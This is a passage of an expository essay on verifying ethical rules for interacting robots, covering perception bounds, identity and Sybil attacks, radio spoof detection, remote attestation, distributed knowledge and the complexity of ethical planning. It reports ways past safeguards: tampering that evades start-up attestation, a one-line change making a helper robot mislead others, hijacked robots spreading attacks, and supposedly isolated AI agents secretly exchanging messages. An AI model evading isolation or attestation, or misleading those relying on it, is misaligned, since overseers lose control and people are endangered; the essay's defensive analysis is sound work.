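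Their guarantee also covers less than is needed in the corridor, because it concerns only the leader's position relative to the follower. The leader transmits its heading and its speed and steering commands by radio, so the follower doesn't sense what the leader is about to do, and the theorem takes these transmissions as given. The exchangeability assumption is delicate here too, because it requires the same controller in calibration and in use, but the margins from calibration change how the follower drives.

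Geng and colleagues aim for higher confidence, 95 per cent over a whole run. Besides the racing car, they studied a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. They divided the track into as many as seven regions, bounded the perception error in each, and then computed every state the car could reach if its errors stayed within those bounds. With seven regions, the computed range of states was about 21 per cent narrower than the best result from an earlier method, which varied the bound over time instead, but the calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds about 95 per cent of the time.

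These bounds come from conformal prediction, which has a proven theorem connecting the camera's actual errors to safety. Earlier work often lacked such a guarantee. For example, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) mentions an earlier method that replaces the camera with a simpler mathematical model, but that method doesn't formally connect the camera's actual errors to safety.

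This theorem limits how often the perception error exceeds a bound, which is weaker than a proof that a robot never breaks its code. If the warehouse has 1,000 runs a day, a 95 per cent guarantee allows the error to exceed the bound in an average of 50 of them. Most of those runs may be harmless, but the guarantee doesn't establish that. To guarantee that the error exceeds the bound in no more than one run in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration runs, and they may need to repeat them whenever the cameras or the lighting change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted proofs for cars because testing takes too much driving, but a statistical bound on perception still requires much of that driving.

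For an engineer who can accept a stated failure rate, a measured bound is clearly better than an unexamined assumption that the sensor works. But the rate is an average. If one run in 20 takes place at dusk, a 95 per cent bound can hold overall while the camera fails on every dusk run, unless the engineers calibrate for dusk separately. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt the guarantee to conditions that differ from those in the original data. So far the method has been tested on an artificial model of perception and on the hill-climbing car.

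## Knowing which robot, and which program, is on the other side

Robot B can't see where a radio message came from, even with a perfect camera. The word "clear" might come from robot A, from another robot using A's name, or from a person with a laptop. In their 2021 model, Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume that each robot has a unique identity that leads to its program. For real robots, engineers have to provide such identities, and any guarantee that relies on the sender's identity also relies on how they do it.

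### Four questions about identity

"Who is it?" can mean at least four things, and different rules depend on different answers.

| Question | A rule that needs the answer |
|---|---|
| Is it a human or a robot? | Take orders only from humans |
| Which individual is it? | Count each robot's vote once |
| Which program is it running? | Accept "clear" only from robots that run the proved corridor program |
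| Who answers for it? | After a collision, notify the other robot's operator |

Knowing which robot is on the other side is rarely enough to work out which program it is running, or vice versa. A robot's serial number stays the same when somebody installs new software, and a thousand robots with different owners can all run the same program. The EU's AI Act can oblige companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that those people may still not know which system it is.

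A can obey the corridor rule without identifying B, because the rule applies whoever receives the message. A does have to tell a person from a robot in the corridor, which gets harder as more robots have human shapes. The cautious design treats anything person-shaped as a person. B, however, needs to know which robot sent the message and what program that robot runs before it relies on a "clear".

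Asimov's laws presuppose that robots are known to be robots, and two Bulgarian writers added laws to require it. In Lyuben Dilov's 1974 novel *Icarus's Way*, a Fourth Law requires a robot to establish its identity as a robot in all cases. Nikola Kesarovski's story "The Fifth Law of Robotics" adds that a robot must know it is a robot. In the story, a humanlike robot that does not know this kills someone with a hug.

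Both additions matter when robots interact. Under the Second Law, B must obey a human's order but not A's, so B needs to know whether a human or A is speaking. A robot that classified itself as human would have no reason to apply the robots' code to itself. But B can't rely on Dilov's law to identify every robot, because a speaker on the radio who doesn't identify as a robot may be a human or a robot that is breaking that law.

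### One robot that poses as many

Suppose B doesn't rely on any single camera, so it asks ten other robots whether the corridor is empty and follows the majority. An attacker has taken over one of the ten. The other nine report a person, the hijacked one reports an empty corridor, and B waits. But if the hijacked robot also sends messages in the names of nine robots that don't exist, B counts ten votes for "empty" against nine and drives in.

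Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved how hard such attacks are to prevent among machines that know each other only through messages. If no trusted authority vouches for the machines, B can test each identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones.

B could test the identities by sending each a different puzzle that takes the weakest robot's processor one second to solve, and admitting only those that answer in time. But if the hijacked robot has a processor ten times as fast, it can solve ten puzzles in that second and keep all ten votes. B must also send the puzzles simultaneously. If it tests the identities one after another, even the weakest robot can pass as any number of them by reusing its processor.

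Vouching has similar problems. If B admits anyone whom 20 admitted identities vouch for, attackers who control 20 identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Even a single weak robot can gain extra identities if the honest robots test it at different times. With 100 honest robots, it can present a different name to each group of 20 and get five identities accepted. A voting scheme that tolerates false votes from a third of all identities then tolerates hijackers in only one-fifteenth of the machines.

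Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, a network can prevent one machine from posing as many only if all machines have nearly equal resources, all test identities at the same time, and each identity is vouched for by more machines than there are faulty ones. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. The problem is much smaller in a warehouse than on a city street, because the warehouse owner can be the central authority and issue one certificate per robot. Robots on a street may have dozens of owners and no common authority.

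Certificates help only if the robots check them. According to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the robot software ROS 2 leaves authentication to the communication layer beneath it, which by default lets any participant join the network without authentication. Once engineers turn authentication on, each robot needs a certificate signed by a shared authority, and protected robots ignore any participant without one.

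A certificate also shows only that the sender holds a particular secret key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes such a key the main basis of trust in an AI agent's identity, since nobody can forge the agent's signature without it. But thieves can steal keys, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that anyone can copy a software agent's key or model indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. Keeping the key inside a chip makes it harder to copy.

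None of this stops a hijacked robot from signing false messages with its own valid key, but certificates would limit it to one vote instead of ten, and the honest robots would outvote it. In 2025, security researchers reported that an attacker who compromised one robot made by the Chinese company Unitree could use it to compromise others nearby. If an attack spread through the warehouse this way, each false vote would come from a real robot with a genuine certificate.

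### Recognising a robot by its radio signal

Robots, unlike the machines in Douceur's model, are physical objects that other robots can locate. The hijacked robot can invent nine names, but it sends all their messages from the same antenna. Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, use this fact to detect invented robots without keys or certificates.

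In their system, "server" robots such as delivery drones serve "client" robots, which report their positions over Wi-Fi. A client's signal reaches the server directly and also by bouncing off walls and obstacles. The server carries two antennas 20 centimetres apart and spins on the spot to measure how much power arrives from each direction. The resulting pattern depends on the surroundings, so an attacker can't simply choose it. The server then gives each client *i* a confidence score between 0 and 1:

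    α(i) = β(i) × (1 − γ(i,1)) × (1 − γ(i,2)) × ...

Here β(i) is close to 1 if the signal comes from the direction of the client's reported position, and γ(i,j) is close to 1 if clients *i* and *j* have the same pattern. The score is therefore low for a client that reports a false position or shares its pattern with another client. An attacker might try to disguise the shared antenna by transmitting at a different power under each name, but the server uses the ratio between the signals at its two antennas, which cancels out the difference in power.

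Gil and colleagues tested this indoors with small wheeled robots as clients, and treated any client that scored below 0.5 as false. They compared it with an older method that uses only signal strength.

| Attacker | False clients detected | Honest clients rejected | Detected by signal strength | Rejected by signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
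| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In a delivery test, a drone received eight requests, only two of them genuine. Visiting all eight would have meant flying about 42 metres on average. With the filter, the drone flew 12 metres, compared with an ideal of 11.

These rates would be good enough for the corridor vote. With a stationary attacker, the filter would let through an average of about 0.4 false votes out of ten and discard about 0.3 honest votes out of nine. But the ten false votes come from the same antenna, so an unusual reading might let several through together.

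The guarantee in the paper's title holds on average. By the theorem, the expected score is near 1 for honest clients and near 0 for false ones, provided that the signal paths and measurement errors are independent and clients transmit often enough. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) makes the same point about such methods in general, because noise always affects radio signals.

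Gil and colleagues also assume that the servers are honest and that each attacker has only one antenna. An attacker with several antennas in different places could presumably produce several patterns. The method can also give honest robots low scores. In a chamber without echoes, an honest client received a low score until it and the attacker were about three degrees apart, as seen from the server. Indoors, reflections made it possible to distinguish the two even when they were exactly in line, so the method suits a cluttered warehouse better than an open field.

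A later paper, *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019), objects that methods like this need bulky sets of antennas. It proposes a robot with one antenna and a few small tags that reflect other robots' signals in turn.

### Proving which program a robot runs

Once B knows that a message really came from A, it still doesn't know whether A runs the program that the engineers proved safe. Remote attestation is a way for a device to prove to a distant machine which software it has loaded. A typical version works like this:

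1. As A starts up, a security chip records a hash of its software, which is a short code computed from the whole program. Changing one line of the program changes the hash.
2. B sends A a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The number prevents A from replaying an old answer.
4. B checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs.

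Attestation provides evidence that the robot in the corridor is running the program that the proof covers. Programs such as FairBot, which cooperate after reading each other's source code, would need something similar, because a robot could send FairBot's code while running different code. *SMCP* (2026) proposes a related security measure for software agents, in which a central registry records a hash of each agent's code or model.

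B has to trust whoever made the chip and whoever keeps the list. Douceur remarks that systems that tie machines to hardware keys implicitly depend on a trusted agency, so attestation relocates the central authority but still needs one. The chip records what A loaded at start-up, so if an attacker changes the program in memory an hour later, a simple version of the scheme will keep reporting the old hash.

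Robots that learn are harder to verify. Suppose two robots leave the factory with identical software, and one spends a year in a warehouse that is empty at night while the other works in a busy hospital. Each adjusts its model of what a person looks like. If the hash covers the adjusted models, it changes with every update and soon matches nothing on the list. Leaving them out lets both robots pass, although they may now respond differently to the same shadow. Designers can avoid both problems by having the chip attest to a fixed governor that the learned part can't alter or bypass. B could then verify only that A's governor is in place, which may be all the information B needs.

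Approved software can also receive bad data. With tape over its sensor, A would pass attestation and still report an occupied corridor as "clear". Because of the halting problem, B can't always predict what a robot will do even if it knows exactly which program the robot runs, so the list should admit only programs proved to meet the ethical constraints.

### Changing one line of an ethical robot

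Altered software is a realistic worry because the alteration can be tiny. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built a robot that helps people and then made it act against them. They used two NAO robots and two marked spots on the floor that served as buttons. Stepping on one spot earned a reward, and stepping on the other earned a penalty. One robot played a human who didn't know which spot was which, and the other was an assistant that did.

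About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. It gave each predicted result one score for the human, *h*, and another for itself, *e*. Each score was higher the further that player ended up from the wrong button. One line of code determined which score the assistant tried to maximise.

| Version | Maximises | What the assistant did |
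|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *h* | Pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *e* | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | −*h* | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

The aggressive version gained nothing for itself. If the human was already heading for the wrong button, it stood still and let it happen.

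Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this danger is inherent in ethical robots. To help people, a robot needs to predict what will happen to them and what they want, and it can use the same predictions to harm them. The corridor program has the same weakness, since swapping its two messages would make A send "clear" only when somebody is there. The experiments show how one robot can mislead another that relies on its signals. They are weaker evidence that robots can manipulate people, because the "human" was a robot programmed to follow any pointing.

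Vanderelst and Winfield consider requiring each robot to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. In their view, preventing unethical robots is beyond the scope of engineering and needs legislation.

That argument is convincing about the builder, since anyone who builds a robot can leave out the check. Other robots are better protected, because B can refuse to act on messages from any robot that can't attest to an approved program, whoever built it, and the one-line change would alter the program's hash. This protects B and the people B might otherwise run into, but not a person whose own assistant points to the wrong button.

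### Registries and the question of who answers

Laws against unethical robots can be enforced only if someone can be held responsible. Andra Keay, who heads the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, includes "Robots should be identifiable" among the principles in Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023). She wants people to be able to find out who owns or operates any robot they encounter, even one they only pass on the pavement, and proposes licence plates linked to a database of owners.

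China has gone furthest in identifying individual robots. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a standard that gives every humanoid robot a 29-digit code. Two digits identify the country, four the company, six the model and 17 the individual machine. Robots without a code are barred from the Chinese market. By late May 2026, more than 100 companies had joined the system and over 28,000 robots had codes.

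One motive is liability: an official of the standards committee, quoted by Zhou (2026) in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, says that without reliable data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect after an accident. The code stays the same for the robot's whole life. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must link the robot to its code again and retest it.

Such a code is useful to an investigator but much less useful to B at the corridor, because another robot could transmit a copy of it, and it stays the same when the software changes. B would need a signature to go with the code, and attestation to learn about the program.

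Most recent work on identifying software agents consists of proposals. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), identity frameworks for agents were at an early stage, and it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a participant's name starts with a label such as "human" or "agent" and can end with a version number. The label alone is an unverified claim, so the protocol has optional extensions for signed messages and verified credentials.

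It can also become unclear who is responsible when one agent passes a job to another. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends recording every delegation in a form that others can verify. For robots, *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) proposes a shared registry of what each robot can do, but the robot that receives a request still decides under its own rules whether to carry it out. A registry entry for A would not, then, oblige B to enter the corridor.

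### Which other robots count

Identifying another robot doesn't establish whether its interests matter. In 2013, Hutan Ashrafian proposed a law under which robots with reason and conscience comparable to a human's should treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". No registry records whether a robot has a conscience, so a designer couldn't apply this law by looking up a robot's identification code.

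In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein approach the problem through the moral community, philosophers' term for everyone whose welfare a decision-maker must take into account. They argue that every system with ethical rules has one, even if its designers never wrote it down. A duty to tell the truth, for example, covers only those who can communicate. A duty to stay in lane protects other motorists but may neglect cyclists and road workers.

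Nashed and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has right of way where two lanes merge into one. It can carry on or let in a car from the other lane, and a car loses one point for every time step it waits. The moral community consists of the other vehicles nearby. Without an ethical constraint, the car always carries on, so they add one with an adjustable tolerance.

Under a utilitarian constraint, the car must choose an action whose total value for all the vehicles is within the tolerance of the best possible total. It always gives way if the tolerance is below 1.8 points, sometimes gives way between 1.8 and 3.8, and never gives way above 3.8. Under a version of the Golden Rule, the car may not reduce any single vehicle's expected value by more than the tolerance. It gives way in some situations if the tolerance is below 0.48, and never does otherwise. When the researchers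 added a risk of accidents, no plan satisfied the Golden Rule with a tolerance below 0.5. They count this as an advantage because designers must then reconsider whether the car should be there.

The planner guarantees that the car respects the constraint, but only towards those the developer included. Nashed and colleagues left out cyclists and pedestrians for simplicity, and they acknowledge that listing everyone takes a lot of computing time and engineering work. They want developers to consult the people affected, with help from social scientists, and to state openly whom they have left out. In the warehouse, if A's designers include only people, A can keep B waiting all day without breaking its ethical code.

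Once robots take each other into account, false identities become an ethical problem as well as a security problem. A utilitarian car adds up everybody's delays, so a car that posed as ten could make its own delay count ten times. The Golden Rule is less vulnerable because it considers each vehicle separately, so ten copies of the same delay weigh no more than one. But a single invented car could still exploit it by reporting an enormous delay.

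## What robots cannot know about each other's actions

Robots that are honest, correctly identified and obedient can still kill someone without knowing it. In Asimov's 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley points out that a robot can break the First Law unknowingly, for example by following an order to add a substance to a person's food when it doesn't know the substance is poison. He therefore restates the law to forbid only what a robot knows will do harm. He adds that a clever criminal could divide a murder among several robots so that none of them could tell what its own task would lead to.

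### Knowledge that no single robot has

The definitions in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) make Baley's point precise. A machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that looks the same to it as the actual one. A group has "distributed knowledge" of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know that fact.

Suppose robot F fills bottles and robot G delivers them. F knows whether a bottle contains water or weedkiller, and G knows whether the bottle is going to the greenhouse or to a guest's bedside.

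| Contents (known to F) | Destination (known to G) | Is the guest harmed? | Can F rule out harm? | Can G rule out harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller | Bedside | Yes | No | No |
| Weedkiller | Greenhouse | No | No | Yes |
| Water | Bedside | No | Yes | No |
| Water | Greenhouse | No | Yes | Yes |

When weedkiller is going to the bedside, F can't tell this case from weedkiller going to the greenhouse, and G can't tell it from water going to the bedside. Only one case fits what both of them have observed. If K stands for what one robot knows and D for distributed knowledge, then:

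    D(harm) is true, but K_F(harm) and K_G(harm) are false

Engineers could correctly prove that neither robot ever does anything it knows to be harmful, and the guest would still be poisoned. Faster processors wouldn't help, because under this definition of knowledge a robot already knows everything that follows from its observations.

Ranked rules have the same limit. Mermet and Simon let the ranking depend on circumstances, but only on those the agent itself can perceive. In one of their examples, a car has a rule of caution, which limits it to 30 km/h on ice, and a rule of respect for other drivers, which requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway. A car that can't detect ice will never rank caution first, even if the car ahead has just skidded.

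### Designing the robots together

One remedy is to write a single rule for the whole household, such as "no guest ever receives weedkiller", and to design F and G together so that they can't break it. Computer scientists call this distributed synthesis. Given a joint specification and a description of what each program can observe, the task is to find programs that will meet the specification whatever happens around them.

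An algorithm can always do this for a single program that observes everything. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to Büchi and Landweber, who treated the problem as a game in 1969. The environment chooses the inputs, the program chooses the outputs, and a winning strategy for the program is the design.

In 1990, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that the problem becomes undecidable with just two programs that receive different inputs and can't communicate. No algorithm can determine, for every specification written in linear temporal logic, whether a suitable pair of programs exists. Linear temporal logic is a language for statements about what always or eventually happens.

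In the proof, each program's input specifies which lines it must output from the log of some computation. The specification requires the two programs' outputs to be consistent whenever the lines are the same or adjacent. Since neither program has access to the other's input, they can be sure of meeting this requirement only if both reproduce the genuine log. The specification also requires the log to show the computation eventually halting. Suitable programs therefore exist if and only if the computation halts, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

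The halting-problem theorems about single robots rule out a general method for judging whether an arbitrary robot is safe, but engineers could still build a safe one. Pnueli and Rosner's theorem applies to the building as well. A model checker can in principle decide whether two finished programs with finitely many states meet a specification, but no general method can find such a pair.

Despite the theorem, engineers may still find a good design for a particular household, and they can automate part of the search. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes bounded synthesis, a search for programs of a fixed size. By repeatedly raising the size, engineers will eventually find a suitable pair of finite programs if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and they won't know whether to keep looking or change the rule.

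### Who has to know what

Whether an algorithm can solve the design problem for every specification depends on how information flows between the robots. In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005) showed that such an algorithm exists if and only if the arrangement contains no "information fork". An information fork is a pair of programs that both receive information from outside, directly or through others, where neither can work out everything the other has received.

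F and G form a fork, because F alone knows the contents and G alone knows the destination. If F also receives G's destinations directly, F knows everything G knows and the fork disappears. Engineers can check for forks quickly, in time proportional to *n*²*v* for *n* programs and *v* variables.

A particular rule may still be achievable when there is a fork. For example, F and G would satisfy "no guest ever receives weedkiller" if F only filled bottles with water. But the engineers no longer have a method that is certain to work for any rule they might add later, such as one that also requires the greenhouse to get its weedkiller.

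The condition also assumes that the programs may differ. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that if all the programs must be identical, the problem can be undecidable even without a fork. This matters for a warehouse that buys 100 copies of the same robot, although its engineers could avoid the restriction by giving some robots different software.

The engineers must also list every channel. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated software agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the designers' list was wrong.

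### Planning for a limited time

Undecidability depends on the robots running without a time limit. If a mission has a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many plans, and a computer could try them all. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000; journal version 2002), worked out how hard it is to find a good plan.

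In their model, the world moves from state to state with probabilities that depend on all the robots' actions, and the team earns a reward at each step. Each robot chooses its actions based on its own history of observations. The question is whether the robots have a joint plan with an expected total reward of at least *K*. In one example, two robots push a box together and lose working time whenever they stop to communicate.

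| Who chooses the actions? | What do they observe? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | The full state | P-complete |
| One robot | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more robots | A different part each | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that computers can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE-complete problems probably take much longer, and NEXP-complete problems certainly do. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases of NEXP-complete problems to take doubly exponential time. Mathematicians have therefore ruled out a fast method here, which nobody has done for useful social laws.

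The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each robot has two possible readings and two possible actions at each step. Over three steps, it can have 14 different histories of readings, which allows 2^14 = 16,384 plans. Two robots then have about 268 million pairs of plans over three steps, and more than 10^37 over five.

The proof of hardness again relies on questioning the robots separately, this time about how to tile a large square floor so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each robot, and each robot names a tile for its position. If the positions are the same, the robots must name the same tile, and if the positions are adjacent, the tiles must match. One corner must have a specified tile. The robots lose a point if they break any of these rules. They can be certain never to lose a point only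 if a correct tiling of the entire floor exists and both answer from it.

The environment gives the positions one binary digit at a time, so specifying them takes few steps. A floor of 1,024 by 1,024 tiles has more than a million positions, but 40 steps are enough. If losing a point represents breaking an ethical code, then deciding whether two robots can be sure of obeying the code on a short mission can be as hard as solving a million-piece puzzle.

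This result is about finding the best plan in the worst case, but a warehouse may do well with a plan that avoids collisions and completes most deliveries. The conference paper left open how hard the problem is for two robots whose combined observations always reveal the full state. The journal version showed that this case is just as hard. The robots' observations may together contain all the relevant information, but that doesn't help much if the robots can't combine them before they act.

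### When messages may not arrive

Robots need a working radio link even if they are designed to share everything. B can use certificates to verify a message from A, but A can't use them to check whether the message arrived. Bollig and colleagues also draw this distinction. It doesn't matter for the original corridor rule, because B waits until it receives "clear".

Some tasks need closer coordination. Suppose people enter the corridor through a door at the far end, and A can keep them out by parking in front of it. The code now has two rules. B may cross only while A is blocking the door and, because the door is also a fire exit, A may block it only while B is crossing. The robots coordinate by radio, and any message may get lost.

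A proposes that they act at ten o'clock:

1. A's message arrives, so B knows the plan. But A doesn't know that B knows.
2. B sends a confirmation, which also arrives. Now A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that its confirmation arrived.
3. A confirms the confirmation. B now knows that A received it, but A doesn't know that B knows this.

Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but the last sender is always unsure whether its message arrived. A fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that two parties who are guaranteed to act together must have common knowledge that they are acting. They also prove that unreliable messages can't create common knowledge of anything that wouldn't be common knowledge without them.

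A shorter argument gives the result for the corridor. Suppose that some procedure never breaks either rule and sometimes gets B across. Consider a run in which the robots act after the fewest delivered messages. The robot that sent the last message acted without knowing whether it had arrived, so it would have acted even if the message had been lost. The other robot would then have had to act as well, so the procedure would have worked with one fewer delivered message. The minimum must therefore be zero, but without any message B would not know the plan and could not act on it. Halpern and Moses state the consequence as a corollary: the only procedure that never breaks either rule is one in which neither robot moves.

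Relaxing one of the rules solves the problem. If A may block the door for a minute when B isn't crossing, A can park there at ten whether or not it gets a reply, and B crosses only if it received the message. As long as their clocks agree, B never crosses with the door open. However, A sometimes blocks a fire exit unnecessarily. If each message has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost and A sends three copies, this happens once in a million attempts.

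Reliable delivery alone isn't enough. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, every message arrives either at once or after a short delay, and neither robot knows which. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes one more delay to establish, so the robots never reach them all. A shared clock solves this because A can include the sending time in the message, and both robots then know that it has arrived once the longest possible delay has passed.

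Robots with a perfect shared clock can coordinate without messages, because the time is always common knowledge among them. For example, engineers could install a social law under which A blocks the door for the first minute of every hour and B crosses only then. A would have to block the door even when B had nothing to carry.

Real clocks never agree perfectly, and Halpern and Moses prove that with any uncertainty about timing, no new fact can become common knowledge in the strict sense. But most tasks need only a weaker form, in which everyone learns the fact within some short interval, and robots can achieve that. In the corridor, A would arrive at the door two seconds early and leave two seconds late, and the code would have to permit those four extra seconds at the door.

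Unreliable messages also affect the design problem. Bollig and colleagues study two programs that exchange messages in rounds. In every round, at least one of the two messages arrives, and each message contains everything its sender has observed so far. Even so, designing such programs is undecidable in general.

The explanation resembles two robots, A and B, sending each other confirmations. In each round, only A's message arrives, only B's arrives, or both do, so ten rounds have 3^10 = 59,049 possible histories. These histories form a chain in which at least one robot can't tell any two neighboring histories apart. The proof uses this chain, which grows with each round, to store the numbers of a simple computer. A general design method could therefore also determine whether any given computer of this kind runs forever, which no method can do.

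Bollig and colleagues also show that, for patterns of message loss that a finite machine can describe, a general design method exists exactly when the robots can repeatedly reach agreement within a fixed time. Earlier work had assumed that both robots learn immediately which messages got through. In that case, a method exists if there is a limit on how many rounds in a row can pass without any delivery. A link that reports deliveries to both robots is therefore very useful, even if it still loses messages.

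### Judging another robot

When robots can't coordinate in advance, they can still assess each other's conduct and stop working with those that behave badly. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) designed a procedure that an agent can use to choose its own actions and to judge those of others.

The agent uses its beliefs and desires to work out which actions are possible and which are desirable. It uses moral values and rules to decide which are moral. For example, an agent supports the value of honesty if it avoids saying anything incompatible with its beliefs. The agent then applies ethical principles, in order of preference, to select the right action. To judge another agent, it replaces some of its own beliefs, rules or principles with the other agent's. It can make the judgement knowing only the other agent's behaviour,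 or with some or all of the other information about that agent.

In the corridor, suppose A sends "clear" and B then sees a person there. B's verdict depends on what it knows about A.

| What B knows about A | What B uses to judge A | B's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the message | B's own beliefs and rules | A lied |
| Also what A believed | A's beliefs and B's rules | A was honest but its sensor failed |
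| Everything A used to decide | A's beliefs, rules and principles | A followed its own code, or didn't |

If B knows nothing about A's beliefs, it condemns an honest robot for a sensor fault. With more information, B can judge more fairly, but the easiest source of information about A's beliefs is A itself, and a robot that had lied about the corridor could also lie about what its sensor reported. Even with complete information, B may find that A followed an ethical code that B's designers would never have accepted.

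*Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* uses a similar procedure to build an image of each agent's ethical behaviour. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) suggests that such judgements could eventually support a measure of trust, since even a fully ethical agent must work with others that may not share its values or consider ethics at all.

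A record of this kind would help B avoid a robot that lies often, but it wouldn't have protected the guest from the weedkiller. A judge with complete information about F would find that F filled a bottle as ordered without knowing where it was going, and would find G equally innocent. Somebody would have to judge the two actions together, using knowledge that neither robot had.

### The cost of weighing every consequence

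Even a robot with all the information would need time to use it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation the main ethical theories require. It finds that some of the problems they pose are undecidable and most are intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows exponentially or faster as the problem gets bigger.

The sources of difficulty vary by ethical theory. An agent that judges actions by their consequences must consider many possible plans, with uncertain causes and only a partial view of its surroundings. An agent that follows duties must apply very general rules and account for other agents' strategies, and its logical reasoning can require a lot of computation. Stenseke links virtue ethics to machine learning, where the difficulty is the computation needed to learn good behaviour from examples.

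He introduces the subject with a salad bar. If the taste depends on how the ingredients combine, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients make more than a billion. Robots face the same arithmetic. If 30 robots can each either go or wait, and the harm depends on the whole combination, there are again more than a billion cases. With 50 robots, a computer that checked a billion cases per second would need 13 days. With 60, it would need about 37 years. (Stenseke's text gives 37 billion years, which is correct for one case per second.)

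Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but his results mostly concern agents that must find the best answer to every problem that arises under their theory. A can check the corridor rule by comparing one message with one sensor reading, however many robots are in the warehouse. This takes little computation, but the rule ignores most consequences. Stenseke describes this as a trade-off between optimality and efficiency, and he sees advantages in hybrids that combine rules with some weighing of outcomes.

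The trade-off is sharper for groups of robots. Simple rules for each robot are easy to apply, but they miss harm when the actions that cause it are divided among several robots. A rule against any combination of actions that harms a guest would cover the weedkiller case, but someone would have to examine the combinations.

### Ways to close the gap

One remedy is to pool the robots' information. If F and G write the contents and destination of every bottle in a common record, a program that reads the record can stop the delivery. Halpern and Moses call this step "fact discovery" and give the example of detecting a deadlock that no single machine can identify.

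Pooling takes time and bandwidth and exposes private information, since the record would show what every guest drinks. In a hospital, it could break the rule that other robots may not learn which patients are ill. Partial sharing may not be enough. Gastin, Sznajder and Zeitoun study systems in which every program that produces an output can receive all the inputs connected to that output as soon as possible. They show that a general design method exists only if these programs can be ranked by how much they know. In one small system, withholding a single bit from one program makes the design problem undecidable.

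A chain of command creates such an order deliberately. A supervisor H could receive everything F and G observe, while F and G carry out its instructions. Only H's program would then need to be designed, and the fork would no longer matter. The same is true of a line of robots in which only the first receives information from outside and each passes messages to the next. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) extends this to tree-shaped systems, such as a server with many clients, if the machines share what they know whenever they synchronise.

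These arrangements can still take a great deal of computation to design. The method for lines removes one robot at a time from the problem, and each removal can make the remaining problem exponentially larger. Once operating, the robots depend on H. If H fails, every robot has to stop or fall back on its own rules, and if criminals take control of H, the other robots will obey them. Orders also take time to arrive, so they may come too late if a person has just stepped into the corridor.

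Where Bollig and colleagues' method works, at any point one robot knows what the other knew a fixed number of rounds earlier, but which robot this is can change. Robots could therefore take turns in command, as long as each can act safely on slightly old information.

Robots can avoid most of the communication if, by default, they refuse to act unless they can rule out harm. In the bottle example, only one of the two robots needs to be cautious in this way, because the poisoning requires both to act. If F is cautious, it never fills a bottle with weedkiller, so the greenhouse gets none. If G is cautious, it never takes an unidentified bottle to a bedside, which also stops deliveries of water. The engineers can choose whichever refusal is less disruptive, and here they would probably choose G's and give it a way to recognise sealed bottles of water.

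Choosing which step needs caution is harder when nobody knows how a criminal will divide the task among robots. The safest choice is then the last step before something reaches a person, such as handing over food, drink or medicine. But a nursing robot that refuses to hand over medicine it can't identify may leave a patient without treatment.
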